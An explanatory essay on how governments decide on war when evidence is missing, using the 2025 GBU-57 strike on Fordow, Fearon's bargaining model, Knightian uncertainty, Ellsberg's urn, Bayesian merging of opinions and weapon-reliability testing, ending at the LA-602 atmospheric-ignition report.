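# Strategic decisions without precedent: untested weapons, first encounters and the limits of prediction

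## Deciding about war without a precedent

Strategic decisions without precedent are choices to attack, wait or concede that depend on something nobody has yet observed, such as how a new weapon will perform against a real target or how a rival will behave the first time one fights it. The United States made such a decision in June 2025. Iran had a uranium enrichment plant at Fordow under nearly 90 metres of rock, and the only non-nuclear weapon with much chance of reaching it was the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound American bomb that burrows into the ground before it explodes. A few days before the strike, NPR's *The U.S. could use 'bunker buster' bombs in Iran* (2025) reported that nobody had ever used the bomb in combat and that its penetration depth was secret. Press graphics showed it reaching about 60 metres, according to a reporter's account on Michigan Public (2025), which would be about 30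 metres short of the plant. A commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, quoted in Scientific American, predicted that several bombs would have to hit the same point.

On the night of 21 to 22 June, six bombers dropped twelve of the bombs on Fordow and a seventh dropped two on another site, Natanz. Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon* (2025) called this the bomb's first known operational use. *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (Lopez, 2025), published by the Pentagon's own news service, described some 15 years of weapon design and planning and reported that the strike had destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities. The Michigan Public account from the same week said that the bomb might not have worked. The years of preparation had reduced the doubt about the bomb, but the evidence from the first days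 after the strike did not settle whether it had worked.

More capable agents, whether governments with better analysts or AI systems that advise governments or act for them, might still fight through misjudgement. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton examines why intelligent, rational actors would end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another available one, and he concludes that capability is not enough to prevent this. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more.) *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is only a little more hopeful. It suggests that AI systems might search for settlements, monitor agreements or mediate, but that handing decisions to more advanced agents could also make conflicts start faster and grow larger.

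### The argument and its rival

The case for doubting that capability is enough has four steps.

1. Some wars begin because a government misjudges an opponent's strength or intentions.
2. Better analysis corrects such misjudgements where the evidence exists.
3. Some evidence comes into existence only when someone first uses a weapon, or when two powers first meet.
4. Capability alone therefore cannot remove the misjudgements that depend on that evidence.

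The war of 1904 between Russia and Japan supports the first two steps. According to the political scientist James Fearon in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region. They also knew far more than the Russians did about Japan's army, which had little combat experience and had gone through a decade of reform. Russia refused to compromise because it thought that Japan would not dare to attack. Russia could have found much of the information it lacked, since the British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a better idea of Japan's strength.

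Some evidence for the third step comes from the fifteenth century. Armies usually adopt new weapons before anyone has fought with them, and Tchaouchev (2025) argues in *Learning When to Fight* that each state must then estimate their value on its own until a battle reveals it to everyone. His example is the fall of Constantinople in 1453, when Ottoman cannon broke the most sophisticated walls in Europe. Using data on 357 sieges in Western and Central Europe between 1443 and 1463, he compared places that received detailed news of the fall early with places that received it late, with transport costs from Constantinople as a proxy for the delay. Regions one standard deviation closer by this measure had about one fewer siege on average in the following decade, and the difference faded as the news reached everyone. Fighting fell even though cannon favoured attackers, and defenders who knew what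 cannon could do were more willing to surrender on terms.

Distance is an imperfect proxy for information, although Tchaouchev tested and rejected the obvious alternative, that states nearer to the Ottomans were uniting against them. The bigger problem is that cannon had been able to batter down walls since improvements in the 1420s and 1430s, and a few early adopters knew it. They learned nothing fundamental from the siege, which spread existing knowledge to others. That fits the second step at least as well as the third.

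A skeptic would argue that the first use of a weapon does teach governments something, but that the part they could not have learned earlier is too small to cause many wars. Physical theory can put limits on a bomb's effects before anyone drops it, and engineers can run tests. Two governments that share what they know should reach similar estimates, and where doubt remains, a cautious government can demand less. Machines might even be better than governments at disclosing information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) studies computer agents that are transparent to one another and can make the release of their private information conditional.

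### Risk, uncertainty and priors

Risk, in the technical sense, exists when people can work out the probabilities, as an insurer does from thousands of house fires. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, exists when neither past frequencies nor an agreed theory provides probabilities. War is one of the standard examples. Stein (2024), in *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism*, quotes John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 listed the prospect of a European war among the matters about which "we simply do not know".

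People estimate probabilities even when they have no precedent to base them on. Stein retells the discussion before the 2011 American raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might have been living. The leader of the CIA team was 95% certain that he was there, most of the others said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. President Obama called it a flip of the coin and complained afterwards of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". They had no set of similar compounds from which to calculate a figure, and only the raid could show whether bin Laden was there.

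An agent's prior is the probability it assigns before seeing the relevant evidence. The agent then raises or lowers that probability as evidence comes in, and two agents with different priors will often reach similar estimates if they share enough evidence. Before a weapon's first use there may be very little evidence, so estimates depend mostly on the prior. Scholars dispute whether rational agents must start from the same prior. Katzenstein (2025), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on uncertainty in world politics, argues that differences in original beliefs can keep later estimates from converging at all.

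### War as a costly lottery

Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys things. If two sides could foresee the settlement a war would end in, they could sign it beforehand and avoid the damage. He treats war as a lottery in which each side has some chance of winning the whole prize and suffers losses from the fighting whatever happens.

Suppose two states, A and B, can divide a territory worth 100 as they like. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 in the fighting whether it won or not. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. A prefers any share above 40 to war. So does B, which gets more than 40 whenever A gets less than 60. Any settlement that gives A between 40 and 60 is therefore better than war for both states. These settlements make up the bargaining range.

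In general, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer a deal that gives A a share *x* if

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The range is as wide as the two costs added together. If A is much stronger, the range moves in A's favour but does not disappear, so an imbalance of power does not explain a war by itself.

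The result rests on three assumptions. First, the sides can divide the prize, or make up for an awkward division with payments. Second, they do not enjoy gambling. If they dislike it, the range is wider and exists even when war costs nothing. Third, they accept that *p* has one true value, even if neither knows it. Fearon also allows for wars in which nobody misjudges anything, because one side cannot trust the other to keep a bargain once power has shifted, and more foresight about weapons would not prevent those wars.

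Neither side in the example knows who would win, but they can still settle peacefully because the even odds already account for that uncertainty. Not knowing who would win is therefore not enough to cause a war, and something else must also go wrong.

### Private information and shared uncertainty

In Fearon's account, the problem is private information, which means that one side knows something the other does not. Under shared uncertainty, neither side knows, however good its analysts are. Private information and shared uncertainty have quite different effects, as a small addition to the example shows.

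Suppose A has an untested weapon. A wins a war with probability 70% if the weapon works and 30% if it fails, and both sides think it is equally likely to work or fail. A's overall chance of winning is therefore still 50%, and the bargaining range still runs from 40 to 60. B can make one offer, which A must accept or refuse. B offers slightly more than 40, A accepts, and there is no war.

Now suppose A tests the weapon in secret, and B learns that there was a test but not the result. The weapon is as likely to work as not. War is worth 60 to A if it works and 20 if it does not. B can offer 60, which A will accept in either case, and keep 40. Or B can offer 20, which A will accept only if the test failed. B then keeps 80 half of the time and fights a war worth 20 to B the other half, an average of 50. B does better on average with the low offer, so there is an even chance of war. In either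 case there is a settlement that both would prefer to war (a share for A between 60 and 80 if the weapon works, between 20 and 40 if it does not), but B cannot tell which range applies.

If state A announces that its new weapon works, its rival B has no reason to believe it, because A would want B to think so even if the weapon had failed. To prove the claim, A may have to reveal the weapon and how it plans to use it, which could destroy its advantage. Japan faced this problem in 1904, when the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese statements about the quality of Japan's forces.

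Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, prove a more general result with a model in which one state can pay to learn its own strength in secret. If learning costs too much, both sides stay equally ignorant and there is no war. War is most likely at moderate costs, when the side making the offer cannot be sure whether its opponent has learned anything. Secret learning sometimes prevents a war, since a state that finds out it is weak may accept an offer it would otherwise have refused. But although testing is one remedy for missing evidence, a private test can create a risk of war that was absent when both sides were equally ignorant.

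This weakens the four-step argument in one place. The absence of evidence does not make two rational sides fight if they have the same doubts and the same prior. The argument works only if they fill the gap with different guesses, because guesses that are too far apart can close the bargaining range. Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational source of such differences. If two staffs draw opposite conclusions from the same facts because the problem is too complicated for them, he calls that bounded rationality, a sort of error that more capable agents should make less often. Tchaouchev finds many ordinary reasons for the guesses to differ: luck in trials, different ideas about how to use a weapon, and military services that exaggerate or play down a weapon's value to protect their budgets.

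Gartzke (1999) goes further in *War Is in the Error Term*, arguing that two sides can write into a settlement whatever both can know in advance. The wars that do happen must therefore come from things that neither they nor outside researchers could observe beforehand. He says analysts may get good at predicting crises and still do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars. In *Testing War in the Error Term*, Coletta and Gartzke (2003) reported a mistake in the article's proof and said that correcting it seems to reduce the advantage of large samples for testing such theories. The verbal argument also proves less about the limits of prediction than it may seem to, because much of what an outsider cannot observe before a war is private information, which somebody has and could in principle reveal.

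### Three kinds of missing knowledge

A weapon's performance is the easiest of the unknowns to predict. Studying the rock over Fordow does not change it, and engineers can test a bomb on similar rock. More capable engineers should make much better predictions, but their mistakes can also go uncorrected for years. During the Second World War, German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite could not serve as a moderator in a nuclear reactor and turned to heavy water, which was expensive and hard to obtain. Tchaouchev blames the error on a shortage of scientists caused by Nazi persecution. By 1942 the Germans had decided that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war.

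An opponent's response is harder to predict, because the opponent has a stake in what one believes. In July 1914 Germany was secretly backing Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and Russia warned that it would not tolerate military measures. The German foreign secretary had dismissed such warnings in advance as "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have had reason to give the same warning if it had been bluffing. The German chancellor did not ask Britain plainly how it would respond, because asking would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Franker diplomacy could have helped, but only up to a point, because a cabinet that has never faced a given attack may not know what it would do.

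The remaining gap is not knowing which possibilities exist. Stein calls this radical uncertainty and distinguishes it from cases in which one knows the options and their consequences but not how likely they are. New weapons regularly create it because at first nobody knows the best way to use them. Before 1940 the French army knew about tanks and seems to have known that German ideas about them were changing. But its own doctrine tied tanks to the infantry, and it expected German armour to move slowly enough to leave France time to mobilise, a mistake that better figures on armour plate would not have corrected.

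An agent that leaves a possibility off its list gives it no probability, and any value of *p* that it calculates from the list also leaves it out. Stein advises decision-makers in such conditions to treat each response as provisional, see what works and adjust. This advice suits policies that a government can carry out in small steps and reverse, but not a surprise attack on a buried enrichment plant.

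## Putting probabilities on events with no track record

Obama's advisers put numbers on something that had no precedent, and economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether such numbers mean anything. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by where they come from. The chance of throwing a six can be worked out from the shape of the die, without throwing it. An insurer's figure for house fires comes from counting past cases. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because his situation is too unusual for him to learn much from counting similar cases. He has to rely on an estimate, and Knight used the word "uncertainty" for situations like this.

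He thought people could still form probabilities under uncertainty. The manufacturer judges how the extension will turn out and also how far he can trust that judgement. Stein complains that Obama's advisers combined the two judgements. An adviser who said 80% might have had good evidence that bin Laden was probably there, or a strong hunch and very little evidence, and the president could not tell which from the number.

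Knight also conceded that the distinction makes no difference to what people do in a single case. Suppose an urn holds three red balls for every black one. Someone who knows this will treat red as a 75% chance, while someone who knows only that the urn holds both colours has to bet as if the chances were even. Both act on a probability, although only the first person's is correct. An insurer benefits when risk is measurable because it can pool thousands of cases and treat the losses as a fixed cost, which nobody can do with one bet. Knight thought people rarely see a decision as completely isolated unless their whole fortune or their life depends on it. A government deciding on a major war is in much the same position.

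The boundary is blurred, since nothing is absolutely unique. The attack on Fordow was the first of its kind, but an analyst could group it with earlier attacks on bunkers, or with the first uses of other new weapons, and would probably get a different success rate from each group. Knight also mentions grouping one person's judgements across all sorts of situations to see how often that person is right.

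Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, was less willing to call the result a probability. He considered roulette not uncertain, life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately uncertain. His list of matters without a calculable probability included a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention. People still have to act, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than it has been before, accept prevailing opinion until something new turns up, and copy the majority. Keynes was writing about investors, and he warned that opinions with so little basis can change suddenly and violently.

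### Reading a prior off choices

Frank Ramsey, a young philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, had years earlier rejected Keynes's view that probability was an objective relation between propositions. He criticised it in a 1922 review, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. In his alternative, published after his death as *Truth and probability* (Ramsey, 1931), he measured a belief by what a person is prepared to do because of it. In one of his examples, retold in the LessWrong post *The Next Swan*, a traveller at a crossroads is unsure of the way. The less confident he is, the further he will walk to ask somebody.

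Bets make the measurement more exact. Suppose a defence minister is equally willing to buy or sell, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if a new weapon works. Her degree of belief that it will work is then 60%. If she also puts a price of $60 on a ticket that pays $100 if the weapon fails, somebody can sell her both for $120, and she will lose $20 whatever happens. If she prices each ticket at $40, somebody can buy both from her for $80, and she will again lose $20. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to $100. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made the same argument in the 1930s.

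This method yields a probability for an event that has never happened, but consistency is a weak test. Prices of $90 and $10 pass it, and so do $10 and $90. Ramsey kept this "lesser logic" of consistency separate from a larger logic. Stein adds that Ramsey thought the method unsuited to real decision-makers, as a frictionless plane is unsuited to real engineering, and that his followers ignored the warning.

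Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the argument its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He considered choices between acts, each of which has a definite consequence in every possible state of the world, and proposed rules for choosing consistently. A person should be able to rank any two acts, and if she prefers one act to a second and the second to a third, she should prefer the first to the third. If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state should not affect which of them she prefers (the sure-thing principle). Savage proved that a person who follows these rules, and several more technical ones, will choose as if she assigned a single probability to every event and a utility to every consequence, and always took the act with the highest expected utility.

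We can find a minister's probability that an untested weapon will work by offering her a choice between two bets. One gives her a prize if the weapon works, and the other gives her the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. We increase the number of red balls until she has no preference between the bets. If that happens at 60 red balls, her probability is 60%. For anyone who accepts Savage's rules, Knightian uncertainty becomes risk, because a prior takes the place of the missing frequencies.

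### Ellsberg's urn

Knight had expected people facing a single bet to treat an estimate like any other probability. Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist and military analyst, described bets in which many people do not. In these bets, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it matches the colour named in the bet.

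| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer red to black, and also prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. Suppose somebody with these preferences has a prior, and let *b* be her probability of drawing black. Yellow then has probability 2/3 − *b*. Her preference for red over black means that

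1/3 > *b*.

Her preference for black or yellow over red or yellow means that

2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*), and therefore *b* > 1/3.

No value of *b* satisfies both. Her taste for gambling cannot explain this. The only prize is $100, so anyone with a prior who prefers $100 to nothing should take the bet with the higher chance of winning. The choices break the sure-thing principle. In each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet she takes, so yellow should not affect her ranking. Without yellow, both pairs offer the same choice between red and black.

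A preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones is usually called ambiguity aversion. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that choices showing this preference are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people do not want to change them to fit Savage's rules.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory that allows for it, maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set *C* of priors that it regards as plausible. It works out the expected utility of an act *f* under each prior in the set and judges the act by the lowest result:

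*V*(*f*) = min<sub>*p* ∈ *C*</sub> E<sub>*p*</sub>[*u*(*f*)].

If *C* includes every possible mixture of black and yellow, this means comparing the worst cases in the table. Red (1/3) beats black (0), and black or yellow (2/3) beats red or yellow (1/3). These are the choices Ellsberg described.

The rule can change the bargaining over an untested weapon. In the earlier example, A and B could fight over a territory worth 100, at a cost of 10 to each side. A would win with probability 70% if its weapon worked and 30% if it failed, so even odds on the weapon gave a bargaining range from 40 to 60. Suppose now that neither side will assign a probability to the weapon working, and that each judges war by its own worst case. A assumes the weapon will fail, so war is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to A. B assumes it will work, so war is also worth 20 to B. They can now agree on any split that gives A between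 20 and 80, a range three times as wide.

Optimism has the opposite effect. A more general rule gives the worst case a weight α and the best case a weight 1 − α. The best case is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to either side, so war is worth 20α + 60(1 − α), or 60 − 40α. If α is below one quarter, each side values war at more than 50 and no division can satisfy both.

The wider range also depends on a settlement having a known value. If A believes that B might build something better while A waits, waiting could be worth only 10 in the worst case, and A will prefer a war worth 20. A government that judges every option by its worst case may therefore attack first.

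### How people actually choose

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) measured these attitudes with data that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In that experiment, 154 people each made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three assets, and each asset paid out in one of three states. The participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but for the other two they knew only that the probabilities added up to 2/3. In a separate experiment, 168 people did the same task knowing that all three states were equally likely.

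Hardly anyone follows a theory perfectly through 50 decisions, so Dembo and colleagues scored how closely each person's choices fitted the theory, from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 means that the inconsistencies disappear if the analyst shrinks the budgets by 10%. People's choices fitted expected utility about as well with unknown probabilities as with known ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

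Expected utility left more behaviour unexplained when the probabilities were unknown. Only 28.6% of participants scored above 0.9 for expected utility with a single prior, compared with 68.2% for a broad class of theories with many priors. A looser theory is bound to fit at least as well, so the gap overstates its success. Dembo and colleagues also tested the rule that weights the worst and best cases. It explained 42.9% of participants better than a more flexible single-prior theory did, while the reverse was true for 44.8%. The best-fitting α was mostly just above one half, which is mild ambiguity aversion. With α at 0.55, the bargaining range in the weapon example would run from 38 to 62, hardly wider than before.

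The experiment is evidence against the idea that everyone avoids unknown probabilities. Some people avoid them strongly, but many choose more or less as Savage recommended. Cabinets may behave differently from people dividing tokens in a university laboratory.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein defend Savage more directly in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as paying to avoid information. Suppose a woman who judges bets by their worst case has bet that a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is black or yellow. Someone looks at the ball, tells her whether it is yellow, and lets her swap black for red if it is not. Given that the ball is not yellow, the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, depending on the urn, and the chance of red is between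 1/3 and 1. Red has the better worst case, so she swaps. But a plan to swap amounts to a bet on red or yellow, which she liked less at the start. If she foresees the swap and cannot stop herself, she should be willing to pay up to about $33 not to hear about the ball (assuming that she cares only about the expected money).

Defenders of ambiguity aversion can reply that she should stick to her plan. This is a fair reply for someone who can bind herself to a plan, but governments often cannot.

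Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people sensibly learn to be suspicious where somebody else can manipulate the odds, and then misapply that suspicion to an urn that nobody has rigged. If they are right, suspicion suits some strategic decisions and not others. It is reasonable when an opponent offers a fight, because the opponent may well know something the other side doesn't. But it would be misplaced in judging how a bomb will perform against the rock over Fordow, since nobody arranged the rock to deceive the bomb's designers.

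### Outcomes that are not on the list

In Ellsberg's urn problem, the player knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Savage did not think that people could usually list the possibilities so completely, and he restricted his theory to what he called small worlds. He compared the theory to the proverb "look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, the proverb would require a person to choose a plan for her whole life now, with a response to everything that might happen. Savage thought this ridiculous, and he doubted that anyone could fully plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way.

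Ken Binmore, a British economist and game theorist, made this restriction central to *Rational Decisions* (2009). In a small world, he argues, a person can imagine every piece of evidence she might receive, ask what she would believe after each, and adjust her prior until those beliefs are consistent. Her prior then reflects everything she has thought of. In a large world, some evidence will surprise her, and it is no longer obvious that she should stay consistent with a judgement she made before the surprise. A French general who had weighed every use of German tanks he could imagine before 1940 would have done better to abandon his model than to update it.

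Unawareness is the harder version of the problem, in which the decisive outcome is missing from the list of possibilities. After listing the ways people differ in handling uncertainty, Knight added events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. The betting method cannot help here because nobody can price a ticket on an outcome nobody has thought of.

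In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a missing possibility turns up. Suppose a government gives its weapon a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of failing, then realises that the enemy might capture the weapon and turn it on its owner. If the government gives this new possibility 20%, under the rule it should shrink the old probabilities in proportion, to 48% and 32%, so that working is still one and a half times as likely as failing.

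Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that such a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. If engineers find a way for the weapon to fail that nobody had considered, the government might reasonably conclude that their earlier checks were poor, and raise the probability of failure relative to success. In any case, the rule does not help before the discovery, when the government has to decide. It could assign 10% to "something we have not thought of", but to calculate an expected utility it would also need to know how good or bad that unknown outcome would be, and Savage's theory does not provide that number.

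### Do precise numbers carry information?

Jeffrey Friedman, an American political scientist, defends numerical estimates on more practical grounds in *War and Chance* (2019). He and several colleagues took hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency and rounded them to coarser values, similar to what an analyst conveys with words such as "likely". The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals. If the exact percentages had been arbitrary, rounding would not have reduced accuracy on average.

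Rounding probabilities can make forecasts less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives each event in a large group a 90% chance, and 90% of them happen. Her average squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If an editor rounds all her forecasts to 75%, the error rises by 0.15² to 0.1125, an increase of a quarter.

The tournament is close to what Knight had in mind when he suggested grouping one person's judgements. The events had little in common, but each forecaster made many forecasts, so a success rate can be calculated for the forecaster even if there is none for the events. This is good evidence against the claim that numerical probabilities in world politics are always meaningless, but weaker evidence about the first use of a weapon. Tournament questions have clear answers that arrive fairly soon, and somebody has to think of a possibility before it can become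 a question. A forecaster who does well on elections and ceasefires may also know very little about how a new bomb behaves in deep rock.

Katzenstein and Seybert are much less comfortable with probabilities. In *Uncertainty, Risk, Power and the Limits of International Relations Theory*, they argue that scholars usually treat world politics as a place of risk only, and so fail to deal with the unexpected. They accept that standard risk models apply where people know what they do not know. Where people lack that knowledge, a government may keep using its old calculations and disregard new factors that fall outside them, which Katzenstein and Seybert call refusal. People who cope better improvise. The paper's examples include migrants, who rely on experience, guesswork and intuition to deal with border guards and gangs along a route that keeps changing.

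Friedman's evidence does not refute this, because it concerns questions that people could write down in advance. But Katzenstein and Seybert do not show that a government would choose better without numbers. A cabinet that refuses to estimate whether its weapon will work must still decide whether to attack, and either choice implies a rough judgment of how likely the weapon is to work. The cabinet could give a range, say how little evidence it has, and treat its list of outcomes as incomplete. Migrants can change their route when a guess turns out badly, but that kind of adjustment is little help to a government that has already launched an attack.

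### Consistent priors that disagree

A prior can be consistent and badly wrong, even if the Bayesians are right on every point. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, which studies how to measure whether choices fit Savage's standard, Helzner (2026) notes that a fully consistent agent can still disagree with an answer key. He also warns against judging a decision by its outcome, which depends partly on luck. The result of a single use of a new weapon may therefore reveal a lot about the weapon but little about whether the government that used it had reasoned well.

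Two sides can also hold consistent priors that disagree. Suppose, in the weapon example, A thinks its weapon is 80% likely to work, while B thinks it is only 20% likely. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. B puts A's chance at 38%, and so its own at 62%. War is then worth 52 to each side, and no division of a territory worth 100 can give both that much. Neither side has broken any of Savage's rules, and no bookmaker could exploit either one alone. Before the weapon is first used, there are no combat data to bring the two estimates closer. With these numbers, the bargaining range disappears once A thinks the weapon is more than 75% likely to work and B thinks it is less than 25% likely.

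## What a model can supply when observations are missing

The two sides in that example could test the weapon together. Each test would bring their estimates closer, and once they were close enough, some division would again suit both better than war. The number of tests needed depends on how firmly the two sides hold their first estimates.

### Two analysts and one weapon

Suppose a weapon works with a fixed probability *r*, its reliability, which nobody knows. An analyst's prior then has to spread belief over every value of *r* between 0 and 1. The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which gives each value a weight proportional to

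*r*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *r*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>.

The mean of the analyst's Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the analyst's probability that the next firing will work. An optimist with a Beta(9,1) prior puts this probability at 0.90, and a skeptic with a Beta(1,9) prior puts it at 0.10.

Now the analysts watch *n* firings, of which *k* succeed. If the reliability is *r*, the probability of that sequence of results is *r*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>. Multiplying the prior by this, as Bayes' theorem requires, gives another beta distribution, with the successes added to *a* and the failures added to *b*. The new estimate is

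(*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

In effect, each analyst starts with ten imaginary firings and adds the real ones. The optimist imagines nine successes and the skeptic imagines one.

| Results so far | Optimist | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 successes in 3 firings | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 59 successes in 59 firings | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 80 successes in 100 firings | 0.81 | 0.74 |

After three successes, the skeptic still thinks the weapon will probably fail. After 100 firings, the two estimates of its chance of success differ by about 7 percentage points. The gap after *n* firings is 8/(10 + *n*), whatever the results, so narrowing it to one point would take 790 firings.

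If A trusts the optimist, B trusts the skeptic and the war depends on a single firing, six tests reduce the gap to 50 points, which is the limit in the bargaining example. A seventh creates a narrow bargaining range. This is true even if all seven tests fail. More analysis of the evidence A and B had before the tests would not have narrowed the gap, since both priors were consistent.

### When opinions merge

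In 1962, the American mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when two people who watch the same endless stream of observations will come to make similar forecasts. *Compatible Measures and Merging* states the condition as absolute continuity, which here means that the second person rules out nothing that the first considers possible. The first person can then be certain that the second's forecasts of the whole future will eventually come as close as she likes to her own. For both to be certain of this, each must rule out nothing that the other considers possible. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this as agreeing on what events are possible.

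This condition is stronger than it sounds. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, describes one person who is certain that a coin comes up heads 30% of the time and another who is certain it does so 75% of the time. Each accepts that any particular run of flips could happen, but rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects. However many flips they see, their forecasts for the next one will differ by 45 percentage points.

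The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement can take. QuantEcon simulated two people watching a coin that came up heads 65% of the time, with priors much like those of the optimist and the skeptic. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differed by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities for some events further in the future still differed by 23 points. In simulations with other coins, they were slowest to agree when heads almost never came up, because the optimist had given such coins very little weight at the start. For the same reason, a skeptic will be just as slow to accept that a weapon almost never fails.

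Analysts can also agree on a forecast that is wrong. Suppose half of a stockpile comes from a good batch, in which 95% of the weapons work, and half from a bad batch, in which 50% do. Two analysts wrongly assume that the whole stockpile came from one batch, but don't know which. If they fire many weapons chosen at random, about 72.5% will work. That result is more likely with a bad batch than with a good one, so both analysts will become almost certain that the whole stockpile is bad and keep predicting that 50% will work. QuantEcon describes the same pattern in a more general model, where the forecasts stay wrong however much data the agent sees.

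Structural model error comes from a wrong or missing assumption in the model. Two governments that share the error can still reach a settlement, but they may pay for a weapon or give up territory based on a wrong number.

### Fifty-nine firings without a failure

A buyer might ignore priors and ask for a demonstration that the weapon is at least 95% reliable. If its true reliability is exactly 95%, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 5.1% for 58 firings and 4.85% for 59. If the buyer requires 59 successes in a row, a weapon below the standard therefore has less than a 5% chance of being accepted. Engineers call this demonstrating 95% reliability with 95% confidence.

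One failure raises the requirement to 93 firings. Demonstrating 99% reliability takes 299 firings with no failures at all.

Even 59 straight successes would raise the skeptic's estimate of the reliability only to 87%, and she would still see less than a 1% chance that it is above 95%. The optimist would put that chance at about 97%.

If all fourteen GBU-57s dropped on Iran had worked as designed, the same calculation would give 95% confidence only that the bomb's reliability was at least about 81%. Even that figure would be generous, because twelve of the bombs fell on one site and any peculiarity of its rock would have affected all twelve.

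### A million simulated firings

Simulated firings cost much less than real ones. In each run, a program picks random values for the weapon's speed, its angle and the hardness of the target, then calculates whether the weapon would work. If the program predicts success in 900,000 of a million runs, the standard error is 0.03 percentage points, so engineers know almost exactly how often the program predicts success.

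Now suppose that the program leaves out a fault. On impact, the shock breaks the fuze in three firings out of ten. The real reliability is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and the program's figure is 27 points too high. With *N* runs, the typical error in the engineers' estimate is

√(0.27² + 0.09/*N*).

With 100 runs the error is 27.2 points, and with a million it is 27.0. The extra runs remove the random error but don't change the structural error. If the optimist and the skeptic counted simulated runs as real firings, both would arrive at the same wrong estimate for the fuze, 90%.

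Ten real firings would probably expose the problem, since a weapon with 63% reliability has only about a 7% chance of working at least nine times out of ten. Engineers can also vary the inputs they are unsure of, such as the hardness of the rock, and see how much the answer changes. This helps only with the uncertainties that someone has put into the program.

Engineers who understand every part of a weapon can still learn a good deal from simulating it, such as how two small weaknesses combine. Each result follows from their assumptions, so its value depends on where those assumptions came from.

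### Why the air did not burn

The best assumptions come from theories tested thoroughly elsewhere. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to consider whether a bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the world. They could not find out by experiment. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, written before anyone had tested a large thermonuclear bomb, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller gave reasons to think this would not happen.

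A fire in the air would spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, but hot electrons radiate energy away, and air is too transparent to trap that radiation. The three physicists compared the two rates at different temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that every collision between nuclei caused a reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions."

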